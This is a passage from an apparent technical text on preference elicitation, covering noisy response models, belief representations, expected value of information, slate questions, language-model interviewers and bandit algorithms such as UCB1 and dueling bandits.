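| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

The best teacher for measuring the gap in value between two options picks the worse option about one time in twelve. Even this teacher would have to answer the same question 230 times, which nobody would tolerate, so practical systems combine answers to many different questions that depend on the same few unknowns.

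Too much noise is as bad as too little. Freedman and colleagues say that asking a professor with $\beta = 0.01$ can be more informative than asking one with $\beta = 50$. The noisier professor's answers do reveal more about the size of the gap in value between two options, but measuring that gap to within one point would take about 40,000 answers, and their experiments ran for 1,000 steps.

A reliable teacher is more useful when the system doesn't yet know which option is better. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated a restaurant recommender that had to learn how much people care about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. It could put each question to any of 21 teachers, whose reliability $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4. The most informative $\beta$ was high at first, when the system was still learning which features were good or bad,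 and fell as its belief narrowed. However, the study measured the accuracy of the belief, not the quality of the recommendations. A system that only has to choose between two restaurants doesn't need to ask how much better one is than the other.

The inversion also needs a value for $\beta$, which comparisons alone can't determine. The answer probabilities depend only on $\beta\Delta$, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every gap leaves them unchanged. This is harmless if the system only ranks options, but it matters when the system weighs a gap against the penalty for asking a question, because the penalty doesn't halve with the gaps.

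One remedy is to ask about a pair whose gap the designer already knows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst outcomes differ by 1, so the error rate on that pair gives $\beta$ directly. Freedman and colleagues show that teachers can be compared with each other even when the gap is unknown, provided they all judge the same pair.

### Storing the belief

The response model affects how a program can store the belief. Fixed error rates suit a belief made of uniform pieces. Suppose the utility of an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the person says yes to a gamble at $l = 0.5$. With error rates of 0.03, the upper half then has probability 0.97 and the lower half 0.03, and the belief is still uniform within each half. A second yes, at 0.75, splits the upper half and leaves 96.8% above 0.75, 3.0% between 0.5 and 0.75, and 0.2% below 0.5. Boutilier uses mixtures of uniform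 pieces in his experiments because they are simple to update. Each repeated question about one outcome adds only one piece, so the doubling described earlier happens only when the questions move between outcomes.

A mixture of Gaussians (bell curves) can describe a smoother belief with fewer parts, though each answer cuts these curves too. (The formula for this update in Boutilier's paper has the two weights swapped. After a yes, the part above $l$ should get the larger one.)

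Boltzmann answers have no sharp threshold, so they change the belief smoothly, but the result no longer has a standard form. Azari Soufiani and colleagues approximate it with a single Gaussian centred on the most probable values. The precision of this curve (one divided by its variance) is the precision of the earlier belief plus the Fisher information from the new answers. If the belief about a gap has a standard deviation of 1, ten answers with Fisher information of 0.197 each raise the precision from 1 to 2.97 and cut the standard deviation to 0.58. This approximation is convenient but works badly when people fall into distinct groups. Half of the ticket customers have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of −1, so a narrow curve centred on either value would miss half of them, and one centred on the average, zero, would miss them all.

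Weighted particles avoid this problem. The program draws perhaps a thousand complete utility functions from its initial belief and weights them equally. After every answer, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as the London agent did with its two kinds of traveller. This method works with any response model, and the particles can form as many groups as people's preferences do. But after many answers, a handful of particles may hold almost all the weight. If none of them is close to the person's own utility function, reweighting can't help, and the program has to generate new candidates. Freedman and colleagues' planner uses particles of this kind.

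### When the response model is wrong

None of these methods protects the system from a bad response model. They only record faithfully what the model implies.

If the customer gives the same answer every time, for example, the "lead by two" policy is worth 0.80 instead of the predicted 0.866. That is less than the 0.85 from asking once, even though the software assigns each booking a 98.8% probability of being right.

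Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of customers behave like this and the rest make independent errors. The policy is then worth $0.866 - 0.066\rho$, which falls below 0.85 once $\rho$ exceeds about 24%. The designer can check for this by measuring how many customers contradict their first answer when the software asks again. That share would be 18% if all errors were independent and about 14% at the break-even point.

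A person's errors can share a cause. *Inversion*, a textbook chapter on learning from people's behaviour, stresses that behaviour depends on circumstances as well as preferences. Its example is a postdoc who writes short peer reviews at midnight after a 60-hour week. A system that ignores the hours will rate the postdoc as less thorough than a professor with time to spare. Fatigue can last for a whole session, so a second review from the same night isn't an independent check. Other distortions are deliberate, or come from people who don't yet know their own tastes.

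Assuming the wrong $\beta$ also harms learning. In simulated navigation tasks, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. A system that overestimates $\beta$ treats mistakes as strong evidence. Suppose the system is deciding whether A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, and the person accidentally picks the worse option. The mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by 2.7 if the system assumes $\beta = 1$, and by 148 if it assumes $\beta = 5$.

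The researchers therefore advise erring on the low side. That makes sense when the system receives a fixed number of answers, as in those simulations, but it can be bad advice for a system that decides whether to ask at all. Suppose the ticket software assumes that answers are right 60% of the time when they are right 90% of the time. Questions look useless, so it books the flexible ticket and gets 0.60 when it could have had 0.866. If it instead assumes 90% when the truth is 60%, it asks too much and gets 0.50 when it could have had 0.60. The underestimate loses more than twice as much, and it also keeps the software from gathering the answers that would reveal the error.

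Ghosal and colleagues found similar results when the robot chose what to ask for. In one test, the simulated person was very reliable at comparisons ($\beta = 10$) and very unreliable at demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$). Using the correct $\beta$ values to select the type of feedback made a significant difference, because the default of 1 made comparisons look less reliable than they were.

Estimating $\beta$ is better than erring high or low. The researchers estimated it by giving people a known goal and checking how well their feedback matched it. In simulation, twenty pieces of such feedback were enough for the robot to learn about as well as if it had known the true $\beta$. The method also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study with seven people, estimating $\beta$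 helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give, and was no worse for comparisons, where people rarely made mistakes. The sample was small, and it is easier to give someone a goal to aim for in a grid world than in a conversation about holidays.

A single $\beta$ may also fit some comparisons and not others, because people pay more attention to some than to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which people choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55%, and B over C 73%. People prefer A to both alternatives, but a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs gives utilities of 0.63 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C, so the system picks B. A separate $\beta$ for each pair would fit the data, but the paper proves that any utilities in the right order would then fit equally well, so the frequency of mistakes could no longer be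 used to estimate the gaps between them.

### Many people, one model

Pooling answers from people with different tastes causes a related problem. Freedman and colleagues cite three well-known language-model training projects that treated all their feedback as coming from a single teacher, although the people involved disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A booking agent that serves one traveller can have the same problem, because its initial belief usually comes from other people's answers.

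Suppose 65% of users prefer A to B by 2 and the other 35% prefer B to A by 5, all with $\beta = 1$. On average, B is better by 0.45. But 57% of the pooled answers are for A, so the inversion formula gives a gap of 0.30 in A's favour. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect because a user who nearly always picks B still gives only one answer per question.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, which adds up the shares of people who prefer an option to each of the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also notes that an option's Borda count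 depends on the alternatives in the data. Adding a third option can therefore change which of the first two ranks higher, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which may suit a chatbot that everyone shares. This doesn't help in the example above, because with only two options the Borda count is a plain majority vote. The paper also objects that treating the whole matter as model fitting hides a choice about whose preferences should prevail.

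A designer who wants the average utility needs to know which answers came from the same person. In the example, repeated questions would soon separate users who pick A 88% of the time from those who almost never do. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per user is not enough to recover the average, and investigates how many are needed. The designer could also ask for rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that rankings of three or more options can identify hidden types of people, which pairwise answers alone can't. A ranking of three options amounts to three comparisons known to come from one person.

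Azari Soufiani and colleagues use data the system already has about each person. In their model, an option's utility is the sum of a part common to everyone, a part that depends on how the person's attributes interact with the option's, and random noise. For sushi, a person's salary might affect how much they care about the price but not how heavy they like the dish to be. The system can then learn from many people without assuming they all want the same thing, but it predicts the same tastes for any two people whose recorded attributes match.

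## Choosing the next question by its immediate value

A system with a belief and a response model can work out in advance what each possible answer would do to its decision. The simplest way to use this is to score every available question as if it were the last, then ask the one with the highest score. The usual score is the expected value of information (EVOI), which came to about 0.05 for the London agent's layover question. In the notation of the Bellman equation,

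$$EVOI(q,b) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q,b)\,\max_d EU(d,b_{q,r}) \;-\; \max_d EU(d,b).$$

The sum is the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, and the last term is that of the best decision now. For each question, the system does the following:

1. List the possible answers and calculate the probability of each under the current belief.
2. For each answer, update the belief as if the person had given it.
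3. Find the best decision under the updated belief and note its expected utility.
4. Average these expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
5. Subtract the expected utility of the best decision available now. The result is the EVOI.
6. Subtract the query cost.

The system asks the question with the highest net value, or decides without asking more if no question has positive net value. After the person answers, it updates its belief and scores the questions again. The rule is myopic, so it assigns no value to answers that are useful only in combination.

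### Information that can't change the decision

Some popular rules for choosing questions don't depend on the decision. Uncertainty sampling selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict, as measured by entropy. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. But an answer can be unpredictable just because people answer carelessly.

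Expected information gain corrects for this. It is the expected reduction in the entropy of the belief, which works out as

$$IG(q,b) = H(r \mid q,b) - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim b}\left[H(r \mid q,u)\right].$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer. The second is the entropy that would remain if the system knew the person's utility function, so it measures only the noise in the answer.

Two more questions that the London agent could ask show how the rules differ. The first is "Window or aisle?" The traveller would answer it reliably, and the agent currently rates the two answers at 50:50, but both airlines assign seats at random at check-in. The second is "Do you like to travel well?", which is so vague that time-savers and money-savers would each say yes half the time.

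| Question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Information gain (bits) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept a layover to save $150? | 0.999 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Window or aisle? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do you like to travel well? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the only useful question last, though by a tiny margin. Information gain rejects the vague question but picks the one about seats. The traveller may care a great deal about seats, so the answer teaches the agent something about their utility function. But both flights offer the same chance of a window seat, so the agent will book the same flight whatever the answer is.

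Another problem with information gain is that it is measured in bits. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.03, that loss can't be subtracted from a gain of 0.38 bits, so a system that maximizes information needs a separate rule for when to stop. EVOI is measured in utility, as is the loss from asking. It also has an upper limit. Certainty about the kind of traveller would raise the agent's expected utility from 0.74 to 0.86, so no question can be worth more than 0.12.

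Experiments with simulated users tend to favour EVOI. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared the three scores in a simulated catalogue of 10,000 items, where 16 randomly chosen users each answered 20 questions. EVOI led to better recommendations at every stage. In a driving simulation, the robot in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, which used EVOI, asked fewer questions on average and scored significantly higher than a version that asked whenever its estimate of the best action's value was too uncertain.

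Information gain is still often easier to compute, because the system doesn't have to find a new best decision for every imagined answer. It also makes more sense when the system doesn't know what it will have to decide later. If the agent might book trains next month and can choose the seats, the seat question is no longer worthless. A designer could include those future bookings in the EVOI if they could describe them, but often nobody can.

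### When the best question is also the best recommendation

Many systems ask people to choose from a set of options, known as a slate. For example, a shop might show a customer five cameras and see which one they pick. The shop's aims seem to conflict, because it wants to show cameras the customer would like to buy, but also cameras whose comparison it would learn the most from. This looks like the gambler's conflict between exploitation and exploration.

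Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that, under certain conditions, the conflict disappears because the best slate to recommend is also the best slate to ask about. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for a person who always picks the option they value most.

In the three-ticket example, suppose the software offers a customer the morning flight, which half the customers value at 1 and the other half at 0, and the flexible ticket, which everyone values at 0.6. If the customer gets the ticket they choose, the expected utility is 0.8. If the software instead treats the choice as an answer, the expected utility rises to 1, because a customer who picks the flexible ticket must be an evening type and the software can book them on the evening flight.

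A slate used as a question is worth at least as much as the same slate used as a recommendation, because the software can always give people what they picked. The software can also build a new slate from its best booking after each answer, here the morning and evening flights. Each customer can then choose the ticket that the software would have booked for them, or another one if they like it more. The new slate used as a recommendation is therefore worth at least as much as the old slate used as a question. This means that no question can be worth more than the best recommendation slate, and that this slate is also a best question.

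The options with the highest expected utility usually don't make the best slate. The flexible ticket has an expected utility of 0.6, against 0.5 for each flight, but the best pair is the two flights, because each customer can find one they love. In simulations with film ratings, Vendrov and colleagues found that a program that built its questions only from the five films with the highest expected utility did well on its first question, but took nine questions to reach a level of regret that better methods reached in five or six.

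The theorem assumes that the person picks without mistakes. With Boltzmann answers, replacing a slate with the best decisions that follow from it can make it a worse question, although the loss is bounded and shrinks to zero as people become more reliable. This happens because noisy answers are more accurate when the options differ more in value. Suppose there are two kinds of hotel guest and two good hotels, and each guest values the hotel that suits them at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. There are also two eccentric hotels, which are worse recommendations because each guest values the one that suits them at 0.8 and the other at 0. With the ticket customers' reliability ($\beta \approx 2.2$), guests pick the hotel that suits them 66% of the time from the good pair and 85% of the time from the eccentric pair. Asking about the eccentric pair and then booking a good hotel therefore has an expected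 utility of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for asking about the good pair.

So the system can explore without making worse recommendations only under certain conditions. The person has to choose from several options, and the system has to be able to recommend anything it can ask about. The result also covers only one question at a time. It doesn't help the London agent much if the agent has to buy a single ticket without showing the traveller any alternatives, because a choice from one option reveals nothing about the traveller's preferences.

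### Searching a large catalogue

Computing the EVOI of one question is easy enough, but the number of possible questions makes it hard to find the best one. A catalogue of 1,682 films has about 1.4 million pairs, and when Vendrov and colleagues tried to score them all, the search took more than a day. A catalogue of a million books would have about 500 billion pairs.

The theorem leads to a shortcut that Viappiani and Boutilier called query iteration. It starts with any slate, finds the best recommendation after each possible answer, makes those recommendations the new slate, and repeats until the slate stops changing. For the ticket customers, who are right 90% of the time about the two flights, the question "morning or flexible?" allows an expected utility of only about 0.75 after the answer. One round of the shortcut changes the question to "morning or evening?", which allows 0.90. But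 each round compares all the items in the catalogue for each answer, which is slow when there are millions of items.

Vendrov and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons. Their program represents each item as a point in a space learned from people's ratings, and a person's utility function as weights on the dimensions of that space. It starts with imaginary items, which can lie anywhere in the space, and moves them in whatever direction increases the EVOI fastest. This is gradient ascent, the standard method for training neural networks, so ordinary machine-learning software can run it quickly.

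The result is a valuable question about items that don't exist. Replacing each one with the nearest real item can make the question useless, because the two real items may differ only in some way that doesn't matter. Instead, for each imaginary item, the program finds the best real item to recommend if the person chose it, and then asks about those real items.

With a million books, 500 sampled utility functions and slates of five, a greedy search that added one book at a time took 17.6 seconds to build a question, while two versions of the gradient method took 3.1 seconds and 1.0 second. With the 1,682 films, the greedy search took 0.04 seconds or less, much faster than both gradient versions. The gradient method also sometimes produced worse questions. On the book data, its first question had an EVOI of about 0.076, against 0.089 for other methods, until the researchers gave it a better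 starting point.

Finding the very best one-step question turned out to matter less than one might expect. On the film data, the exhaustive search reduced regret fastest over the first two questions. But it needed six questions to cut regret to about a tenth of its starting value, and a crude method needed only five. The crude method drew two utility functions at random from the belief and asked the person to compare the favourite film of each. The researchers suspect that the exhaustive search fell behind because it looks only one question ahead. (All of the users were simulated, and they answered according to the response model that the programs assumed, so these results are probably optimistic about real use.)

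Whole items can also be hard for people to compare. Few people could say which of two cars they prefer when the cars differ in thirty ways, and judging a film they haven't seen is nearly as hard. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) therefore uses questions about a few attributes at a time. It assumes the utility function is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few attributes. This assumption also reduces the computation needed for EVOI, and the program was fast enough for interactive use on a problem with 26 variables.

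The parts may share attributes. Suppose one part of a traveller's utility depends on departure time and airport, and another on airport and hotel. Adding 0.2 to the first part and subtracting 0.2 from the second for every trip through Heathrow leaves all total utilities unchanged. A number in one part therefore has no meaning by itself, and a question about it has no definite answer. The program can avoid this problem by fixing the hotel at some default while asking about departure times and airports. The questions can leave out attributes that share no part with these two. The program still needs a few questions about complete outcomes to put the parts on a common scale.

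Biyik and colleagues extend one-step questions to attributes with no agreed definition, such as how funny or thought-provoking a film is. Their program learns what such a word means from the tags users attach to films. It finds the direction in the space of films that best separates those tagged "funny" from the rest, and rates a film as funnier the further it lies in that direction. It can then show a slate of films and ask, "Would you prefer something funnier than these?" The response model assumes that the person compares the slate with an ideal film they have in mind.

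In the simulated catalogue, questions about attributes worked about as well as choices between items at first, then stopped helping because there were only five attributes to ask about. The best results came from asking the person to pick an item and then say how it could be better, which isn't surprising, since the person gives two answers. Ranking quality was also 10–15% higher when the program allowed for its uncertainty about what the words meant than when it treated the learned meanings as exact.

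The theorem about slates doesn't cover questions like "funnier than these?", and the slate that makes such a question most informative may contain nothing the person wants to watch. The researchers therefore score each question by a weighted average of its EVOI and the expected utility of the films on show. In a small synthetic test, weighting the two equally greatly improved the films shown during the questioning, with little effect on how much the program learned.

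### Systems that ask in ordinary language

Language models let a system ask questions in plain words and interpret the replies, but the system still needs a way to choose each question. Three systems from 2026 choose using a calculation separate from the language model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which finds out how a new user would like a chatbot to write its answers. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) interviews investors and recommends a portfolio. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions from a survey and uses the answers to adjust a language model to the person's values. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) studies what happens without a separate calculation, when the language model itself judges what is worth asking.

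| Work | Belief | What it maximizes | Users | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Distribution over a hidden description of the user, learned from other people's profiles | Information gain or uncertainty of the answer, chosen separately for each dataset | Simulated | Three language models, one trained for this task, and the population average |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 200 weighted particles, each a set of weights on preferences such as risk tolerance | Expected drop in uncertainty about the ranking of portfolios, with corrections | Simulated by a language model | Two earlier elicitation systems, plain language models and reduced versions of GUIDE |
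| Xu and colleagues | Bell curve over 32 numbers that describe the person's values | Expected information about the answers it has to predict | Real people's recorded answers, plus one simulated dataset | Standard adaptive testing and several language-model methods |
| De Lima and Yang | None | The model's probability of saying "Yes, this is worth pursuing" | Simulated, answering at random | Random selection |

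None of these scores is EVOI, although Dong and colleagues' agent shows that a language-model system can use EVOI. CAPE's information gain covers everything about the user that its model can represent. VISTA comes closer to EVOI because it counts only information about the questions it will later predict. The seat question would score zero if none of those depended on seats. But an answer that raised the probability of a prediction from 70% to 90% would still add to the score, even though the prediction stayed the same.

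GUIDE's score has a similar weakness. If one portfolio is clearly the best for an investor and the only doubt is which of two others comes second, settling that doubt reduces the uncertainty about the ranking by one bit but doesn't change the recommendation. With 75 portfolios and only 200 particles, almost every particle may also produce a different ranking. The score would then measure little more than how evenly the weight is spread over the particles.

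Choosing questions well did not help CAPE very much. When it picked them at random, it needed six questions to do as well as it otherwise did with five. The researchers scored the chatbot's final answers from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model trained on the task by reinforcement learning averaged 68.5. Assuming that every user had average preferences, and asking nothing, scored 75.5, so the five questions added about five points.

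Most of CAPE's improvement over the population average came from the correlations it had learned between preferences. A user who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so CAPE can use one answer to infer preferences it never asks about. Without these correlations, its results stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. This makes sense because each user cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria CAPE could ask about, so most direct questions would miss them.

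Prior knowledge also explains much of GUIDE's early lead. GUIDE starts with knowledge from a survey of real investors and uses its first turns, the discovery stage, to find out which considerations matter to the person. After one turn, its average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for the two earlier systems. A reduced version that had the same starting knowledge but could then ask only for comparisons between two portfolios began at 0.279. Versions without that knowledge or the discovery stage began above 0.44.

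By the fifth turn, GUIDE's regret had dropped to 0.038, but for some investors it then rose and fell. For two of the five investor profiles, the version limited to comparisons ended with lower regret than the full system. Tiwari and colleagues think that some late questions looked informative but disturbed a belief that was already accurate. Exact Bayesian updates with a correct response model don't make decisions worse on average, so if their explanation is right, the response model is probably wrong for some types of question, and a better selection rule alone wouldn't fix that. The test also suited GUIDE, since the simulated investors' utility functions were linear in the portfolios' features, as GUIDE assumes.

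VISTA provides better evidence about people, because most of its tests use real people's survey answers. One test used World Values Survey answers from 848 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, which the system had not seen in training. VISTA could ask each person up to 10 of 131 questions, then predicted their answers to eight others. It stopped asking when the best remaining question scored below a set fraction of the score of that person's first question. The researchers chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

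On average, VISTA stopped after 8.1 questions and achieved 93.5% of the accuracy improvement that the full questionnaire would have brought. Standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale and stops when it has located them precisely enough, achieved at most 42.2%. The difference between the two amounts to 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. If both percentages refer to the same total, the full questionnaire improves accuracy by only about three points. On a second survey, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. In a simulated test about food, adaptive testing stopped after 10 comparisons and VISTA after 14.7, and each achieved around 95% of the improvement it could have gained from all 20.

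VISTA's stopping rule adapts to the person, but it doesn't account for the burden of answering another question. The rule only compares each question's score with the first one's, so someone whose first question was barely useful may get as many follow-ups as someone whose first question was very useful. Recorded answers also don't show what happens when a live respondent gets bored or answers differently because of an earlier question.

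De Lima and Yang, who also wrote *YIELD*, question whether EVOI applies to interviews at all. The usual argument for EVOI is that two questions can each yield one bit and still differ in value. A recruiter cares whether a job candidate would relocate, but not whether they prefer coffee to tea. But EVOI is undefined without a decision, and a journalist or an oral historian may have no particular decision to make. An interviewer who learns by chance that the candidate worked at NASA will want to hear more, whether or not it affects a decision.

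They therefore tested the judgement of 11 open-weight language models by giving each a goal and a piece of information, and measuring the probability that it would call the information worth pursuing. The models often disagreed. For example, when the goal concerned opposing collectivism, the largest Llama model gave a score of 1.00 to the argument that a multi-party system makes it harder to form majorities, while the largest Qwen model gave it 0.00. In simulated interviews of 100 steps, the models covered between 23 and 45 topics, and random selection covered 33. The simulated respondent confirmed or rejected each view by coin toss, so the study shows how differently the models behave but can't show which would make the best interviewer.

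A Bayesian system with an explicit belief gives repeated questions a low value without any special rule, because once it has a reliable answer, asking again would hardly change its belief. The language models, which lack an explicit belief, needed an instruction to do this. When the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored near-repeats of confirmed views at 0.26 if it could see the earlier conversation and 0.82 if it couldn't. With a neutral prompt, seeing the conversation made almost no difference (0.89 against 0.90). The 7-billion-parameter version gave near-repeats a high score even with the instruction.

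## Bandit rules: UCB, Thompson sampling and dueling bandits

Bandit rules need much less information and computation than EVOI. The simplest ones track only each option's average reward so far and how many times the system has tried it. But they rely on seeing a reward after every choice, which an elicitor often can't do, so they need adapting before they can handle preferences.

### The UCB1 rule

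Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed the best-known of these rules, UCB1. It tries every arm once, then always chooses the arm with the highest index,

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the arm's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries so far.

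Suppose a music service has played one song 15 times with an average rating of 0.6, and another 5 times with an average of 0.4. With $t = 20$, the first song's index is 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and the second's is 0.4 + 1.09 = 1.49. The service plays the second song, despite its lower average, because five plays give only a rough estimate of its average rating.

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from the true mean. After $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds their average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Substituting the UCB1 bonus for $\varepsilon$ gives $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$, which is 1 in 160,000 when $t = 20$. An arm's index is therefore almost certainly at least as high as its true mean. The arm with the highest index is worth trying because it is either good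 or undertested. The bonus of an untried arm also grows slowly with $\ln t$ between trials, so UCB1 never permanently stops trying any arm.

Designers often replace the $\sqrt{2}$ in the bonus with a constant that they tune, which is how Phan, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling*, write the rule. (Their subject is planning, where programs use UCB1 to decide which branch of a search tree to examine next.)

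Lai and Robbins had already shown that regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* proves that a simple rule can achieve this growth rate at every point in the process, and not only in the long run. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best arm's mean and arm $i$'s, the regret of UCB1 satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

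The proof requires rewards within a known range, drawn independently from distributions that never change. The system must also see each reward before it chooses again.

The bound grows logarithmically, but its constants are large for a system that deals with one person. With two machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, the bound after 100 rounds is 369, although pulling the worse machine every time would lose only 10. The bound drops below the loss from always pulling the worse machine only after about 7,100 rounds. UCB1 may do much better than its guarantee, but the bound is too loose to predict how it would do with someone who answers ten questions.

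### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and explores by chance instead of adding a bonus:

1. Start with a belief about how good each arm is.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random from the belief.
3. Choose the arm that is best under that hypothesis.
4. Observe the reward, update the belief by Bayes' rule, and return to step 2.

Suppose the ratings in the music example are likes and dislikes, so the first song has 9 likes from 15 plays and the second has 2 from 5. If every average was equally plausible at the start, the belief about the first song is now a Beta(10, 7) distribution, with a mean of 0.59, and the belief about the second is a Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 0.43. A random draw from the second song's distribution is higher than a draw from the first's about 23% of the time, so Thompson sampling plays the second song with that probability, whereas UCB1 is certain to play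 it.

This 23% is also the probability that the second song is the better one, given the system's belief. The system therefore explores less as it becomes surer of the answer. Phan and colleagues cite experiments in which Thompson sampling converged faster than UCB1 when there were many arms and rewards were sparse.

### What UCB leaves out

A bandit problem with a prior belief about the arms is a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the arms' true average rewards, which never change, just as the user's utility function never changes in Boutilier's model. Each pull is an action, and its payout is both the reward and the observation. In principle, the Bellman equation gives the best policy for any prior and number of rounds.

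The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. When each reward is a like or a dislike, a belief depends only on how many likes and dislikes each arm has received. A computer can work through the about 4.6 million possible sets of counts for two arms over 100 rounds, but ten arms have about $3 \times 10^{22}$, which is too many to work through.

UCB1 avoids this computation by leaving out most of what the POMDP takes into account. It has no prior, so it must try every arm once, even if earlier customers hated most of them. A catalogue of 10,000 films would require 10,000 ratings before the formula could be used. UCB1 also treats the arms as unrelated, so a low rating for one horror film does not lower the index of another.

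UCB1's index also doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. If the music service had only one more song to play, exploring would be pointless, and it should play the first song, which has an expected rating of 0.59. UCB1 would still play the second, at 0.43. The index doesn't include a query cost either. A designer could subtract one from each arm's reward, but UCB1 would still pull arms forever because it has no option to stop.

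Thompson sampling does use a prior, and its belief can link the arms. If the system draws a complete utility function, for example, one rating can change its estimates for a thousand films. But Thompson sampling also ignores the number of remaining rounds, so it would play the second song 23% of the time even in the last round.

### Three ways to turn elicitation into a bandit

UCB1 can't learn which arm is best if the system never sees a reward. Without rewards there are no averages, only the bonus, which is always largest for the arm with the fewest pulls, so the rule would pull all the arms equally often. With the machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5, it would lose an average of 0.05 per round, or 50 over 1,000 rounds, and never improve. Using the system's own guess at the reward doesn't help, because each pull would still add one to $n_i$ and shrink the bonus even though the system had learned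 nothing.

Thompson sampling fails differently, because it chooses the best action as if a single hypothesis were true. Under that hypothesis it has nothing to learn from asking, so it never asks a question that carries a utility penalty. The London agent would book the direct flight with probability 0.6 and the layover with probability 0.4, for an expected utility of 0.67, which is worse than the 0.74 from always booking the direct flight. Because the agent never finds out how the traveller liked the trip, its belief would stay the same and it would keep booking at random.

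A designer using a bandit rule therefore has to decide what an arm is and what the system will observe in place of the hidden utility.

| Arm | Reward | What the system must observe |
|---|---|---|
| An option, such as a song | The person's rating of it | A rating after every choice |
| A pair of options | The utility of the options shown, which stays hidden | Which of the two the person preferred |
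| A type of question | The information in the answer | The answer, and some measure of what it taught |

In the first arrangement, which is the closest to a slot machine, the music service plays a song, receives a rating and applies UCB1 unchanged. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) argues that ratings are noisy and expensive to collect. Differences between people's scales don't matter if the system serves only one person, but if that person grows stricter over a session, the songs' average ratings change and UCB1's guarantee no longer applies. People also have to try an option before they can rate it, which is reasonable for a song but not for a flight.

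The system chooses what to ask as well as what to offer, so types of question could be treated as arms, but the reward for asking runs out. A shopping assistant, for example, might choose between asking about the budget, showing two products and asking an open question, with the reduction in the entropy of its belief as the reward. The London agent starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which kind of traveller it is serving, so all its questions together can't be expected to yield more than that. UCB1 assumes that an arm's average reward never changes, so it would tend to repeat a question that had worked well even after getting a reliable answer.

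Trial and error is also less necessary here, because a system that can measure the information in an answer usually has a belief and a response model, and can calculate the expected gain before asking. Using a bandit this way makes more sense across many customers. The system starts with the same belief for each new customer, so the average value of an opening question is fairly stable, and UCB1 could learn which opening question works best. A service without a response model could use a visible result as the reward, such as whether customers keep what they buy.

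The remaining arrangement, with pairs as arms, is the dueling bandit. Most of the recent theory is about this one.

### Choosing between two options

In each round of a dueling bandit, the system shows a person two options and sees only which one they preferred. It can't simply count a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0 and run UCB1, because an option's share of wins depends on its opponents. With Boltzmann answers and $\beta = 1$, an option worth 2 beats an option worth 1 in 73% of comparisons, while an option worth 0 beats an option worth −2 in 88%. The option worth 0 wins more often, although it is worth much less than the option worth 2.

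If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best arm is simply the one with the highest utility. Without such a model, "best" can mean several things. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, list four definitions from earlier work:

- The Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time.
- The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options.
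- The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the others.
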